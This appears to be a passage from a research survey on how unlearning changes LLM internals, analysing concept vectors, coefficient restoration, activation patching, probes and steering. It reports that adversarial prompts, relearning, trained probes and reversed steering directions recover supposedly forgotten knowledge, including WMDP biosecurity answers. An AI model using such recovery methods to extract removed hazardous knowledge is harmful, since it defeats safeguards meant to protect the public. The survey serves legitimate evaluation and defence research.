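Fine-tuning changed the model's answers about the concept much more than Needle did, but it left the concept vector almost unchanged, so damage to this vector can't explain why the model stopped giving its old answers. The small weight changes described earlier make this result less surprising. GA with a KL penalty moved the average concept vector in LLaMA2-7B-chat by a distance of 0.005. Spread over 4,096 entries, that is about 0.00008 per weight, roughly what a low learning rate does to weights in general. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to think that fine-tuning avoids concept vectors in particular. Taking the same measurements on randomly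 chosen value vectors would settle whether it does.

The most informative row is the one for NPO restricted to value vectors. In that run, training could change only the matrices that hold the value vectors, and the concept vector still kept 198 of its 200 words. The loss of the old answers must have come from small changes spread over many of the model's 352,256 value vectors.

MEMIT had a larger effect on the concept vectors than fine-tuning did, partly because the researchers targeted the layers where it made its edits, which they did not do for fine-tuning. For each concept, they applied MEMIT to the layer that held the concept vector and the three layers before it.

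### What the noise does

Needle changes less than 0.001% of the model's weights, yet it cuts the overlap between the model's new and old answers about the target concept by more than half. Damaging a randomly chosen concept vector instead left the overlap close to 1, so the target concept's vector clearly matters for questions about that concept. But Needle also changed answers about other concepts, where the overlap fell to 0.534, not far above the 0.462 for the target. These answers hardly changed in the validation test, where the researchers used noise alone, so the gradient ascent that Needle applies after the noise is the likelier cause.

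The noise that Needle adds is also more than five times as long as the original vector. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 entries has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$, which matches the measured distance of 6.43. A cosine similarity of 0.179 then implies that the original vector had a length of only about 1.2. The model adds this noise to the residual stream whenever the concept comes up.

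The answers look like those of a model with this problem. Asked which school Harry Potter attends, the LLaMA model treated with Needle wrote "Harry Pot R P" followed by fragments of an explanation, and its answer about the Deathly Hallows was mostly the letter R. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter would presumably produce a fluent wrong answer or reply "I don't know." Some of Needle's effect may therefore be collapse confined to one topic. Setting the vector to zero would test its contribution more cleanly, because that would remove the contribution without adding anything.

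### Coefficients before and after

A model can also keep a value vector intact but use it less by lowering its coefficient. Hong, Yu and colleagues measured the coefficients for ten concepts in LLaMA2-7B-chat, using ten questions on each. They then repeated the questions with adversarial prompts, which are worded to get a model to answer when it otherwise would not.

| Model | Plain question | Adversarial prompt A | Adversarial prompt B |
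|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 3.34 | 3.58 |
| GA with KL penalty | 2.14 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| DPO | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.16 |

Unlearning lowered the average coefficient by 14% with GA and 43% with DPO, and both adversarial prompts raised it again. The average coefficient of the other vectors in the same layers stayed near zero throughout. Some of the knowledge returned as the coefficients rose. The model unlearned with GA and a KL penalty gave Harry Potter's school as "Watford Boarding School for Magical Children" in response to a plain question, but as Hogwarts under an adversarial prompt.

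Hong, Yu and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the knowledge and that adversarial prompts get around the suppression. The claim about adversarial prompts is less certain, because the same prompts also raised the original model's coefficients by 34% and 43%, compared with 43% to 52% in the two unlearned models. Most of the increase therefore comes from an effect the prompts would have on any version of the model. The unlearned models' coefficients also remained below the original's under the same prompt. The prompts raised the coefficient above 2.50, the original model's level on plain questions, for GA but not for DPO.

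The 14% drop after GA also seems too small to explain the change in the model's answers alone. Other contributions to the residual stream must have changed too, or the later layers must have processed them differently.

The researchers also compared how well the methods withstand adversarial prompts at different strengths of unlearning. At settings where BLEU on other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, Needle kept the score on the target concept at 0.05 or less in LLaMA2-7B-chat, even under adversarial prompts. The fine-tuning methods scored more than 0.4 higher at the same retention. For MEMIT and Needle, more damage to the concept vector generally went with less recovery. This supports the idea that intact vectors make recovery easier, though a low BLEU score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it writes broken text whenever the topic arises.

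### What one vector leaves out

The researchers chose these concepts because each had one clear vector, and damaging it spoiled the answers. They say this makes Needle's performance effectively an upper bound for any method on the benchmark. Editing one vector may not work as well for an ordinary concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that a concept may be spread over several MLP vectors or share one with other concepts.

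Even for the selected concepts, some of the knowledge is stored outside the concept vector. After Needle, LLaMA2-7B-chat's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs about the concept still had a BLEU overlap of 0.628 with the original ones. In OLMo-7B, MEMIT, which edits about 44,000 value vectors, could give better results than Needle. Hong, Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens when several vectors hold the knowledge. Translating the questions into German lowered the coefficients in all three LLaMA models, including the original. The researchers suspect that the model partly relies on other vectors for the same topic in another language.

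Some of the knowledge may be stored outside the MLPs. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edited only the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. For each of 18 concepts, they subtracted the components that the concept's characteristic tokens share, which affected at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on four-option questions about the concept to 45.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

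The effect of damaging the embedding for "Hogwarts" does not seem to come from the model failing to recognise the question. Replacing the same embeddings with an average one should make the words at least as hard to recognise, yet accuracy was still 69.6%. Editing both MLPs and embeddings also limited accuracy after relearning to 35%, compared with 70 to 76% for earlier methods. Changing the MLP value vectors alone can therefore leave usable traces elsewhere.

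Conversely, a fact may no longer reach the output even if the vectors that store it have not changed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing where the facts were stored. They first trained two models on TOFU's retain set, which gave them a version of each that had never been taught the forget set. They then taught each model the forget set, updating only a random tenth of the value vectors. Finally, they unlearned those facts with four losses, including NPO and RMU, updating either the vectors that held the facts or a different random tenth.

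Updating the vectors that held the facts brought no measurable advantage over updating other vectors. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for balancing forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the vectors that held the facts and 0.625 for the others, and none of the differences across losses and models was statistically significant. The researchers then trained the Llama model directly to reproduce the MLP outputs of the never-taught model at every layer. Updating vectors that had never held the facts worked about as well as updating those that had.

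A model can thus bring its MLP outputs close to those of a model that was never taught the facts, while the vectors that store the facts stay unchanged, because the other vectors compensate for them. An intact concept vector is therefore weaker evidence that the concept still reaches the hidden states. The facts remain in the weights, however, and anything that disturbs the compensation could expose them. A tenth of all value vectors also offers far more room for such compensation than a single concept vector.

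In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this fragility. They trained personal details of invented people into known, randomly scattered weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then checked which weights unlearning changed. Their score is the chance that a weight holding forget-set data ranks above one that doesn't, so a method that picked weights at random would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed the addresses well but scored 0.515. GradDiff restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

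After brief further training on other people's details, the restricted model leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, it did no better than SimNPO. The advantage for email addresses may also be partly due to the different loss or to the restriction itself. Running GradDiff on an equally large random set of weights, as in the experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, would show how much was due to location. Before the further training, the restricted model was also slightly better at forgetting and retention. The cause is uncertain here too, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no such advantage when they kept the loss the same and changed only which vectors they updated.

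How much a concept vector should change also depends on the goal of unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, note that removing the influence of a particular forget set may require little change to the weights, while removing a concept spread through the model may require a lot. A model trained without Wikipedia's articles about Harry Potter would probably still have a vector for him. An intact vector therefore counts against a method only when the goal is to remove the whole concept, as it is in ConceptVectors.

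### A network small enough to read completely

In a model with seven billion weights, researchers can't rule out that traces of a concept remain somewhere they haven't looked. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying unlearning in tiny networks whose weights researchers can read directly. It built on *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), which proposed that networks represent each feature as a code across several neurons and that researchers can find these codes in the weights.

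The networks have two layers and learn to determine whether a logical formula is true. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false variables in four groups of four, called clauses, and is true if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of particular clauses, so the clauses are visible in the weight matrix. Other neurons keep the network from labeling false formulas as true. Each clause represents a concept, and the unlearning task is to make the network stop detecting one clause while still detecting the rest.

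The researchers compared three methods and tuned each until the network detected none of the target clause's examples. GA trained the network against the target clause, and task-vector subtraction reversed the weight changes that extra training on that clause produces. Distillation trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on the other clauses only, so its result is the closest of the three to a network that was never taught the target clause.

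GA left the weights for the target clause pointing in practically the same direction. The cosine distance from the original, which is 0 for an identical direction and 1 for an unrelated one, was 0.000 in the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 in those that prevent false alarms. For task vectors it was 0.004 and 0.017. A network can miss a clause even after so little change in direction. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of four variables and responds only when the sum exceeds 3.9. If every weight falls to 0.97, the sum is 3.88 and the neuron no longer responds. The cosine distance is exactly zero because shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change their direction.

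Distillation gave distances of about 1, but this is weak evidence by itself because a new network would assign its neurons differently even if it had learned the target clause. Relearning gives a better comparison. The researchers trained each network for up to 60 further steps and recorded when it again detected 80% of the target clause's examples.

| Method | Trained on the target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses only |
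|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 7 steps | 9 steps | 37 steps; 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 10 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps; 17% never recovered |
| Distillation | 17 steps | no run recovered | no run recovered |

These are median times for formulas whose clauses have no variables in common. After GA, nearly half of the runs recovered the target clause when trained only on the other clauses. When clauses shared variables, this recovery became more common, occurring in 83% of GA runs and every task vector run. Since the new training data contained no examples of the target clause, the recovered clause must have come from the weights that unlearning left behind.

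Kodama and colleagues also asked whether the old encoding itself came back or whether random drift was enough to undo a slight change. For the weights between one clause and one neuron, let $d_0$ be the step from the unlearned weights back to the original ones, and $d_f$ the step that further training actually took. The share of that step lying along the line back to the original is

$$\frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}$$

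Random steps in four dimensions would give an average share of about 0.42. After training on only the other clauses, the share for the target clause was between 0.98 and 1.00 with both GA and task vectors, so random drift is a poor explanation. The share is the same whether the weights moved towards the original or away from it, but the clause came back, which makes movement towards the original much more likely.

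The high share may partly reflect the simplicity of the task. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so their weights tend to rise and fall together, and any training that strengthens them all would look like a return to the original encoding. The weights for the other clauses also moved mostly in the direction of their original values, which suggests that the whole network was returning towards its earlier state. Language models lack this simple symmetry, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to them.

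## Which components produce the forgetting: restoring parts of the original model

Comparing weights shows where unlearning changed a model, but many of those changes may have nothing to do with its new answers. To find the changes that cause the new answers, researchers can put one part of the original model back into the unlearned model and check whether the old answer returns. In 2024, Hong and colleagues did this for three components they thought fine-tuning might alter in ways that interfere with recall: the value vectors, the coefficients and attention.

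### Three restorations

The researchers made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Star Wars for LLaMA and diabetes for OLMo. The forget texts for OLMo came from its training corpus, and those for LLaMA came from an open replica of its training data. The researchers used two unlearning methods, DPO and a version of GradDiff that uses a KL penalty to preserve other knowledge.

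The researchers copied the value vectors directly from the original model into the unlearned one. To restore coefficients and attention outputs, they gave both models the same question and replaced the unlearned model's coefficients or attention outputs with the original's. Each test covered five consecutive layers, which made the effects easier to see.

Their Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) measures how far a restoration brings the model's raw output scores back to the original's. Let $E_{\text{unlearned}}$ be the mean squared difference between the unlearned model's scores and the original's, and $E_{\text{restored}}$ the same difference after the restoration:

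$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The averages cover 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions about a concept. If the error falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the KRS is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.9. The score is 0 if the restoration leaves the error unchanged and 1 if it eliminates the error.

Squaring the errors makes recovery look more complete than it is. At a KRS of 0.9, the typical difference in a token's score is about a third of what it was before restoration, since √0.1 is 0.32. At a KRS of 0.3, it is 84%. The KRS also covers the whole vocabulary (32,000 tokens for LLaMA2) and doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Raising every token's score by 1 would count as an error even though it leaves the probabilities the same.

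Hong and colleagues ran the tests in two ways. In the first, they let the restored part affect the rest of the unlearned model, so restoring attention in one layer could also change the coefficients in later layers. In the second, they held the other two components at their unlearned values. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for LLaMA and the second for OLMo.

| Restored part | KRS, other parts free to respond | KRS, other parts held fixed |
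|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 and 0.4 | about 0.08 and 0.2 |
| Coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Restoring attention began to help at about layer 15 of 32, and restoring coefficients at about layer 20. Most of the benefit from restoring attention disappeared when the coefficients could not change in response, so attention had helped mainly by changing the coefficients after it. Hong and colleagues concluded that coefficients in the last few layers are mainly responsible for the forgetting, and that fine-tuning does not change the knowledge stored in the value vectors.

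The coefficient result does support part of this conclusion. With the original coefficients restored in the last layers, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced something close to the original output. Those value vectors must still work, which agrees with the nearly unchanged concept vectors described earlier.

The score below 0.001 is weaker evidence that changes to the value vectors played no part in the forgetting, because each test restored only five layers and left the small changes in the other 27. Small changes of this kind can cause forgetting, since they were the only possible cause when Hong, Yu and colleagues let NPO train only the value vectors. Restoring the value vectors in all 32 layers at once would be a better test.

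Hong and colleagues also expected that changing the late coefficients would affect answers to unrelated questions. They trained models with DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL penalty and GradDiff, and compared each model's answers with the original model's after each pass through the forget set. As answers about the target concepts moved away from the original's, so did answers to 50 unrelated questions. This fits their explanation, but changes almost anywhere in the network could have the same side effect.

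### Copied activations carry the answer

The three restorations are not equally powerful. Restoring value vectors changes some weights, but the unlearned model still computes the answer itself. Restoring coefficients copies in numbers that the original model computed while answering the same question. Those numbers depend on the hidden state from the original's earlier layers, so if that state already favours "Ron", the copied coefficients reflect that preference.

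Restoring attention outputs and coefficients together brings in even more. The hidden state at the end of a 32-layer model is

$$h^{32} = h^{27} + \sum_{\ell=28}^{32}\big(a^{\ell} + M^{\ell}\big)$$

If both restorations cover the last five layers, and the value vectors there have barely changed, the whole sum is practically the original model's except for $h^{27}$, which still comes from the unlearned model. A high KRS would then mean that the changes in $h^{27}$ have little direct effect on the output. They could still cause the forgetting, because in an ordinary run the last five layers compute their contributions from $h^{27}$.

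Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, showed how much information a copied activation can carry by copying one into a model that had never been trained on the facts being tested. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except the forget set, which was 5% of the data. They then ran the second model on each forget-set question and replaced one hidden state, at the position used to predict the next token, with the first model's.

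Without the copied hidden state, the never-taught model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers, since many of them are easy to guess from the preceding words. With it, the model predicted all of them. Copying at the last layer is almost certain to work, because only the output matrix is applied after it. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the earliest layer at which copying worked and continued to work at every later layer. They found that the hidden state already contained the complete answer at intermediate layers, at depths that varied widely from token to token.

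A model can therefore produce an answer it was never taught after receiving an activation from a model that knows the answer. So the large recovery from restoring late coefficients does not show whether the unlearned model still had the knowledge. We would expect that recovery whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or suppressed it, as long as the late layers could still turn a hidden state into words. However, Kim and colleagues copied whole hidden states, while Hong and colleagues copied coefficients. Restoring coefficients in a never-taught TOFU model would show how much of the 0.8 comes from the copied answer alone.

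The result also shows that readout does not depend on whether the model learned the forgotten facts. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that unlearning should stop the answer from forming and leave readout intact, as it is in a model that was never taught the facts. On this view, a method that mainly disturbs late coefficients produces a different kind of model, even if its answers are similar.

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by copying hidden states in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. The original model can still retrieve the fact in later layers from the tokens that name the subject, which probably explains why replacing the earliest hidden states has little effect. The comparison with a never-taught model accounts for this, because the original could also retrieve the fact when it received that model's states.

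The score is 0 if the unlearned model's hidden states support the right answer as well as the original's do, and 1 if they support it no better than those of a model never taught it. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, the best configuration of GradDiff scored 0.515, NPO 0.619, RMU 0.667, and DPO trained towards "I don't know" 0.686. Ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored 0.251. By this measure, GradDiff and DPO removed much of the knowledge from the hidden states, which a change to the final readout alone would not do.

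These averages give more weight to layers where the never-taught model's states do more harm, which tend to be late layers. One example is the forgotten genre "historical fiction" in one of the DPO models. The table shows how far the log-probability of the right answer fell after copying states from each model, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

| Layer | Copied from the never-taught model | Copied from the unlearned model | Ratio |
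|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

Unlearning had weakened the fact more in later layers, as the account by Hong and colleagues would predict, but most of it remained even at the last layer. The procedure supplies the correct words of the answer up to the genre, so a model can assign the genre a high probability and still reply "I don't know" when it has to start the answer itself.

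### Which words in the question still matter

Forgetting might also change how the model uses the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied this with a method called UNPACT, which needs no access to hidden states. It removes one token $x_i$ from the prompt $x$ and measures how much less likely the model's answer $y$ becomes:

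$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y)$$

Here $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If removing "Scotland" lowers it from −0.2 to −0.9, the contribution of "Scotland" is 0.7. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens. The researchers describe them as the model's focus, but the method measures how much each token affects the answer and does not directly measure what attention heads do.

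The similarity between two models was the number of key tokens they shared, divided by the square root of the product of their key-token counts. If each model has four key tokens and they share three, the similarity is 0.75. The focus counted as kept when the similarity was above 0.5. The study covered six unlearning methods, including versions of GA and NPO with a retain term, RMU and task-vector subtraction, and used two Llama models and Qwen3-14B.

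| Forget set | Focus kept when the answer was still right | Focus kept when the answer was forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP biosecurity | 24.3% | 18.0% |

On the news articles, the share fell most for NPO with retain-set training, from 81.1% to 24.0%. For RMU it fell only from 66.7% to 56.9%. One question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted. The original model answered 6.5%, and "Scotland" and "rise" were among its key tokens. After unlearning, it answered 7% and no longer relied on those words.

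Zhang and colleagues concluded that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. Forgetting and disrupted focus are linked on the news articles, but the forgetting could be causing the change in focus. They calculated each model's key tokens for the answer that model gave, so on a forgotten question they compared two different answers. A wrong answer may well depend on different words, whatever the reason it is wrong. Scoring the same correct answer in both models would remove this difference, and testing a model that was never taught the material would show how much the focus changes just from not knowing the answer.

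A shift in focus is neither necessary nor sufficient for forgetting. More than a third of the forgotten news answers kept the original focus. On WMDP, the focus had shifted for about three-quarters of the questions that the model still answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format makes models rely less on the key words.

The models could still recall some of the forgotten answers, which is stronger evidence of suppression. Changing only the prompt brought back 51.2% of forgotten answers about the news, 30.7% about the books and 54.4% on WMDP. Sampling several answers to the ordinary prompt recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%, respectively. The WMDP figures are the hardest to interpret, because a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right one of four options when it gets several attempts. Guessing correctly is much less likely on open questions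 about the books.

When unlearning went too far, the models ignored every token in the prompt and produced strings such as rows of dots. Zhang and colleagues attribute this collapse to losses that penalise common words like "when" and "did" along with the names and facts. Eldan and Russinovich had noticed a narrower version of this problem with the phrase "my name is".

### Where the lost probability goes

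GA and NPO make the forget set's words less likely without specifying which words should replace them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, call the result a probability seesaw. The mathematics of a single GA step shows why the next most likely word tends to rise first. Let $z_t$ be the raw output score of the target word, $z_j$ that of any other word, $p$ their probabilities and $\eta$ the step size. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step would change them by

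$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j$$

If "Ron" has a probability of 0.6 and "Hermione" 0.3, the score for "Ron" falls by $0.4\eta$ and the score for "Hermione" rises by $0.3\eta$, more than any other word's score. The word that replaces "Ron" may therefore be part of the knowledge the model was supposed to forget.

Xu and colleagues observed this on KnowUnDo, a benchmark that includes private details of invented people. After NPO, the second most likely token in the original Llama-2-7b-chat became the most likely. GA suppressed the original top tokens further, and unrelated tokens ranked highest. Gemma-2-2b-it originally put most of its probability on one token, and unlearning lowered that peak and spread the probability more evenly.

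They also decoded the hidden state at each layer into words for a prompt about a man's mailing address. In the original model, "address", "location" and a fragment of "Colombia" appeared before the answer. In the NPO model, "address" still appeared before layer 20, but from that layer on the decoded word was repeatedly "at". This late change fits the layers at which restoring coefficients began to help.

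The NPO and GA models in this analysis were badly damaged, however. When asked how fans could contact one of the invented people, both wrote only "at at at". GPT-4o rated their fluency on the forget set at 1.11 and 1.01 out of 5, compared with 4.90 for the original. They kept only 26% and 6% of the knowledge in the retain set. Their MMLU scores fell by only about one percentage point, so the damage was concentrated on questions like those in the unlearning benchmark. The analysis is therefore better evidence about how this concentrated damage happens than about how a fluent model forgets a fact.

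ReLearn, the researchers' proposed method, avoids the seesaw by training the model on reworded questions paired with vague, fluent answers that leave out the private details. The resulting model scored 4.94 for fluency and kept 74% of the retain set's knowledge. For the mailing-address prompt, its middle and later layers favoured "located", "address" and the man's first name, but not the answer. This doesn't establish that the answer was removed, because the logit lens and activation patching can give very different results. In the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while activation patching gave 0.21.

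Xu and colleagues traced the strongest internal connections between the prompt and the output, which they call knowledge circuits. With a low threshold for counting connections, the circuits after GA and NPO looked much like the original model's, while ReLearn's had fewer connections to the names and private details. With a higher threshold, the original and ReLearn models had no connections left, but the GA and NPO models still had some, mostly involving the form of the question, such as "How does … background …?". They take this as a sign that GA and NPO had attached the forgetting to question patterns instead of to particular people.

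This method and UNPACT measure different things, so that reading doesn't necessarily conflict with UNPACT's finding that collapsed models ignore every word in the prompt. A strong connection can carry a signal from the question's wording to the output even if removing any one word leaves the model repeating "at".

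## Whether the forgotten knowledge can still be read from hidden states

Copying the original model's hidden states into another model shows that late layers can turn a formed answer into words, but not whether an unlearned model still forms the answer. Many papers now claim it does, and that unlearning leaves the knowledge intact and breaks only the readout.

### How a readout can hide what the hidden states hold

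Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give this claim a mathematical form. Raising every word's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the last hidden state along a direction $v$ does exactly this, nothing encoded along $v$ can affect the output. For an output matrix $W$, the distance of a direction from this ideal is

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big|$$

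Let $S$ be the content of the correct answer, $R$ the last hidden state, $Z$ the next word and $C$ the prompt together with the words generated so far. Hidden states for answers with content $S$ have an average position $\mu_S$ along $v$ and scatter around it with variance $\tau^2$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem gives a lower bound for the hidden state and an upper bound for the output:

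$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ follows a normal distribution. With a variance of 4, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 0.80 units of information about the answer, and the output contains at most 0.0004.

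The proof of the lower bound uses only the hidden state's position along $v$, since ignoring the other directions can't add information. For the upper bound, switching from one answer to another changes the word scores by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the answers' average positions, apart from a constant that cancels, so a small $\varepsilon$ makes the two output distributions almost identical. Because $\varepsilon$ depends on the output matrix and the other quantities depend on the layers below it, training can reduce what the output reveals without changing what the hidden states hold.

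The theorem's assumptions fit a real transformer badly. It requires the scatter to be independent of the prompt, but in a transformer the prompt determines the hidden state. The upper bound also counts only the information about the answer that the output adds to the prompt. In a deterministic network this is zero even for the original model, so the bound can't distinguish a model that answers correctly from one that has forgotten. The argument about directions that raise all scores equally doesn't depend on either assumption. It proves that a readout can hide a fact, but only experiments can show whether unlearning does this.

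### Training a new readout

To test this, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix at each layer of several unlearned models. They used 80% of the forget-set questions to train each matrix and the other 20% to test it. These matrices generated whole answers, unlike the probes in the WMDP study, which picked one of four options.

One question about the BBC news articles asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but for both models the new output matrix at layer 28 gave 2005. Across the news articles, the unlearned models reproduced almost no text word for word, while the probes recovered a substantial amount from several layers. On TOFU, nearly every method leaked more from its hidden states than from its output.

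Most surprisingly, the probes that wrote free answers recovered more from RMU than from the other methods. RMU scored 31.2% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, closer to guessing than SimNPO (41.6%) or NPO (42.5%), and earlier linear probes had found little in its hidden states. The new output matrix is also a linear map from hidden states to word scores, so a more flexible kind of probe can't explain the difference from those earlier results. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a model can fail a multiple-choice test merely because unlearning disrupted the ranking of a few option letters.

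A probe trained on forget-set answers may learn some of the facts itself. On TOFU, a random split would put about 16 of the 20 questions on each author into the training data. A new output matrix for the study's 1-billion-parameter Llama model has over 260 million weights, enough to store many of those answers. The study did not train the same probes on a model that was never taught these facts, which would have shown how many answers they can give without reading them from hidden states.

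The proposed fix, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains against such probes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell\in P}\mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\text{probe}}$$

where $P$ is a set of chosen layers and $\mathcal{L}^{\ell}_{\text{probe}}$ is the error of the best probe at layer $\ell$. The minus sign rewards the model when even that probe reads the forget set badly. NPO supplies the forget term. Reading four layers adds about two hours of training.

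The table gives scores from 0 to 100, where lower means less recall. The relearning columns show recall after brief training on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand relearning.

| Model | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, 64 sampled answers | News facts | News facts after relearning | News text after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | 63.7 | – | – |
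| GradDiff | 22.4 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| SAM | – | – | 42.3 | 50.1 | 41.3 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | – | – | – |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 26.8 |

PARS resisted relearning best on the news articles, where it reduced recovered text by 35% and recovered facts by 10% compared with SAM. (The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, but its results table doesn't support those figures.) On TOFU, its score after relearning was 20.4, the same as NPO's. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, PARS still leaked almost as much as NPO. Training against probes therefore makes the forgotten knowledge harder to recover, but is far from removing it.

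### Where forgetting appears in a multilingual model

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* looked for the readout problem without training a probe. The researchers translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, and used DPO to make it forget two authors. For each question, they compared the hidden state at the last token before and after unlearning. The two states pointed in almost the same direction through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. For Chinese, the change in the earlier layers was somewhat larger.

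Tests across languages suggest why a late change could be enough. A model taught the facts in English scored 11 out of 100 when asked in German, but 61 points higher when told to answer the German questions in English. It could retrieve the facts from a German question but had trouble expressing them in German. Another model, taught in Turkish, scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones, yet unlearning the English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The researchers suggest that the languages share an internal representation of the facts, and that unlearning mostly affects the later steps that produce words.

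The similarity scores by themselves are weak evidence that the facts remained. Even unrelated questions have similar hidden states in these models. Attention also tends to bring a fact to the last token only in later layers, so the early states at that position may contain little of the answer in any model. A model never taught these facts might therefore match the original there just as closely. The researchers also compared the unlearned model with the base model, which was not trained on TOFU, and found that unlearning did not return it to the base model's state. But a model never taught these facts would also differ from the base model, because it would have learned about the other 198 authors.

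Stronger evidence comes from steering, which shifts hidden states along a chosen direction while the model runs. For each layer, the researchers computed one direction that captured the average effect of unlearning a different set of authors. Reversing that shift recovered more than half of the lost performance on English questions in Qwen, and about 90% in Gemma2-9B. These directions came from English questions only, but they also restored answers in the other four languages. With directions computed from Chinese questions, recovery in Qwen ranged from 38% for Russian to 68% for English.

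An average over other authors contains none of the forgotten answers, so they must have come from the unlearned model itself. Random directions of the same size also restored a little, but much less. The effect also appeared in Gemma after GA and NPO, with best scores between 42% and 81% depending on the language. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the forget set itself to choose the strength of the shift. They also cover only facts about two authors, taught in a short round of fine-tuning.

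*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) edited different layers and used the logit lens to check whether the knowledge remained. After edits at layer 30, the probability of the correct English answer at intermediate layers was 29.42%, compared with 29.39% before, which is unsurprising because an edit can't affect earlier layers. After edits at layers 9 and 16, it was 1.50%. This result is more informative, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the knowledge was gone, because the logit lens can miss knowledge that is still present, as in the "historical fiction" example.

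### Restoring features in image classifiers

Another way to test the readout is to restore only the part of a hidden state that represents the forgotten concept. Researchers can look for that part with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active features. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of feature values $z$ and sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions:

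$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Because only a few features are active at a time, many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a kind of object.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method to image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens, on two sets of ten image classes. They made it forget birds in one set and gas pumps in the other. For each class, they chose the 20 or 40 features whose activity best predicted it. Switching those features off in the original model lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

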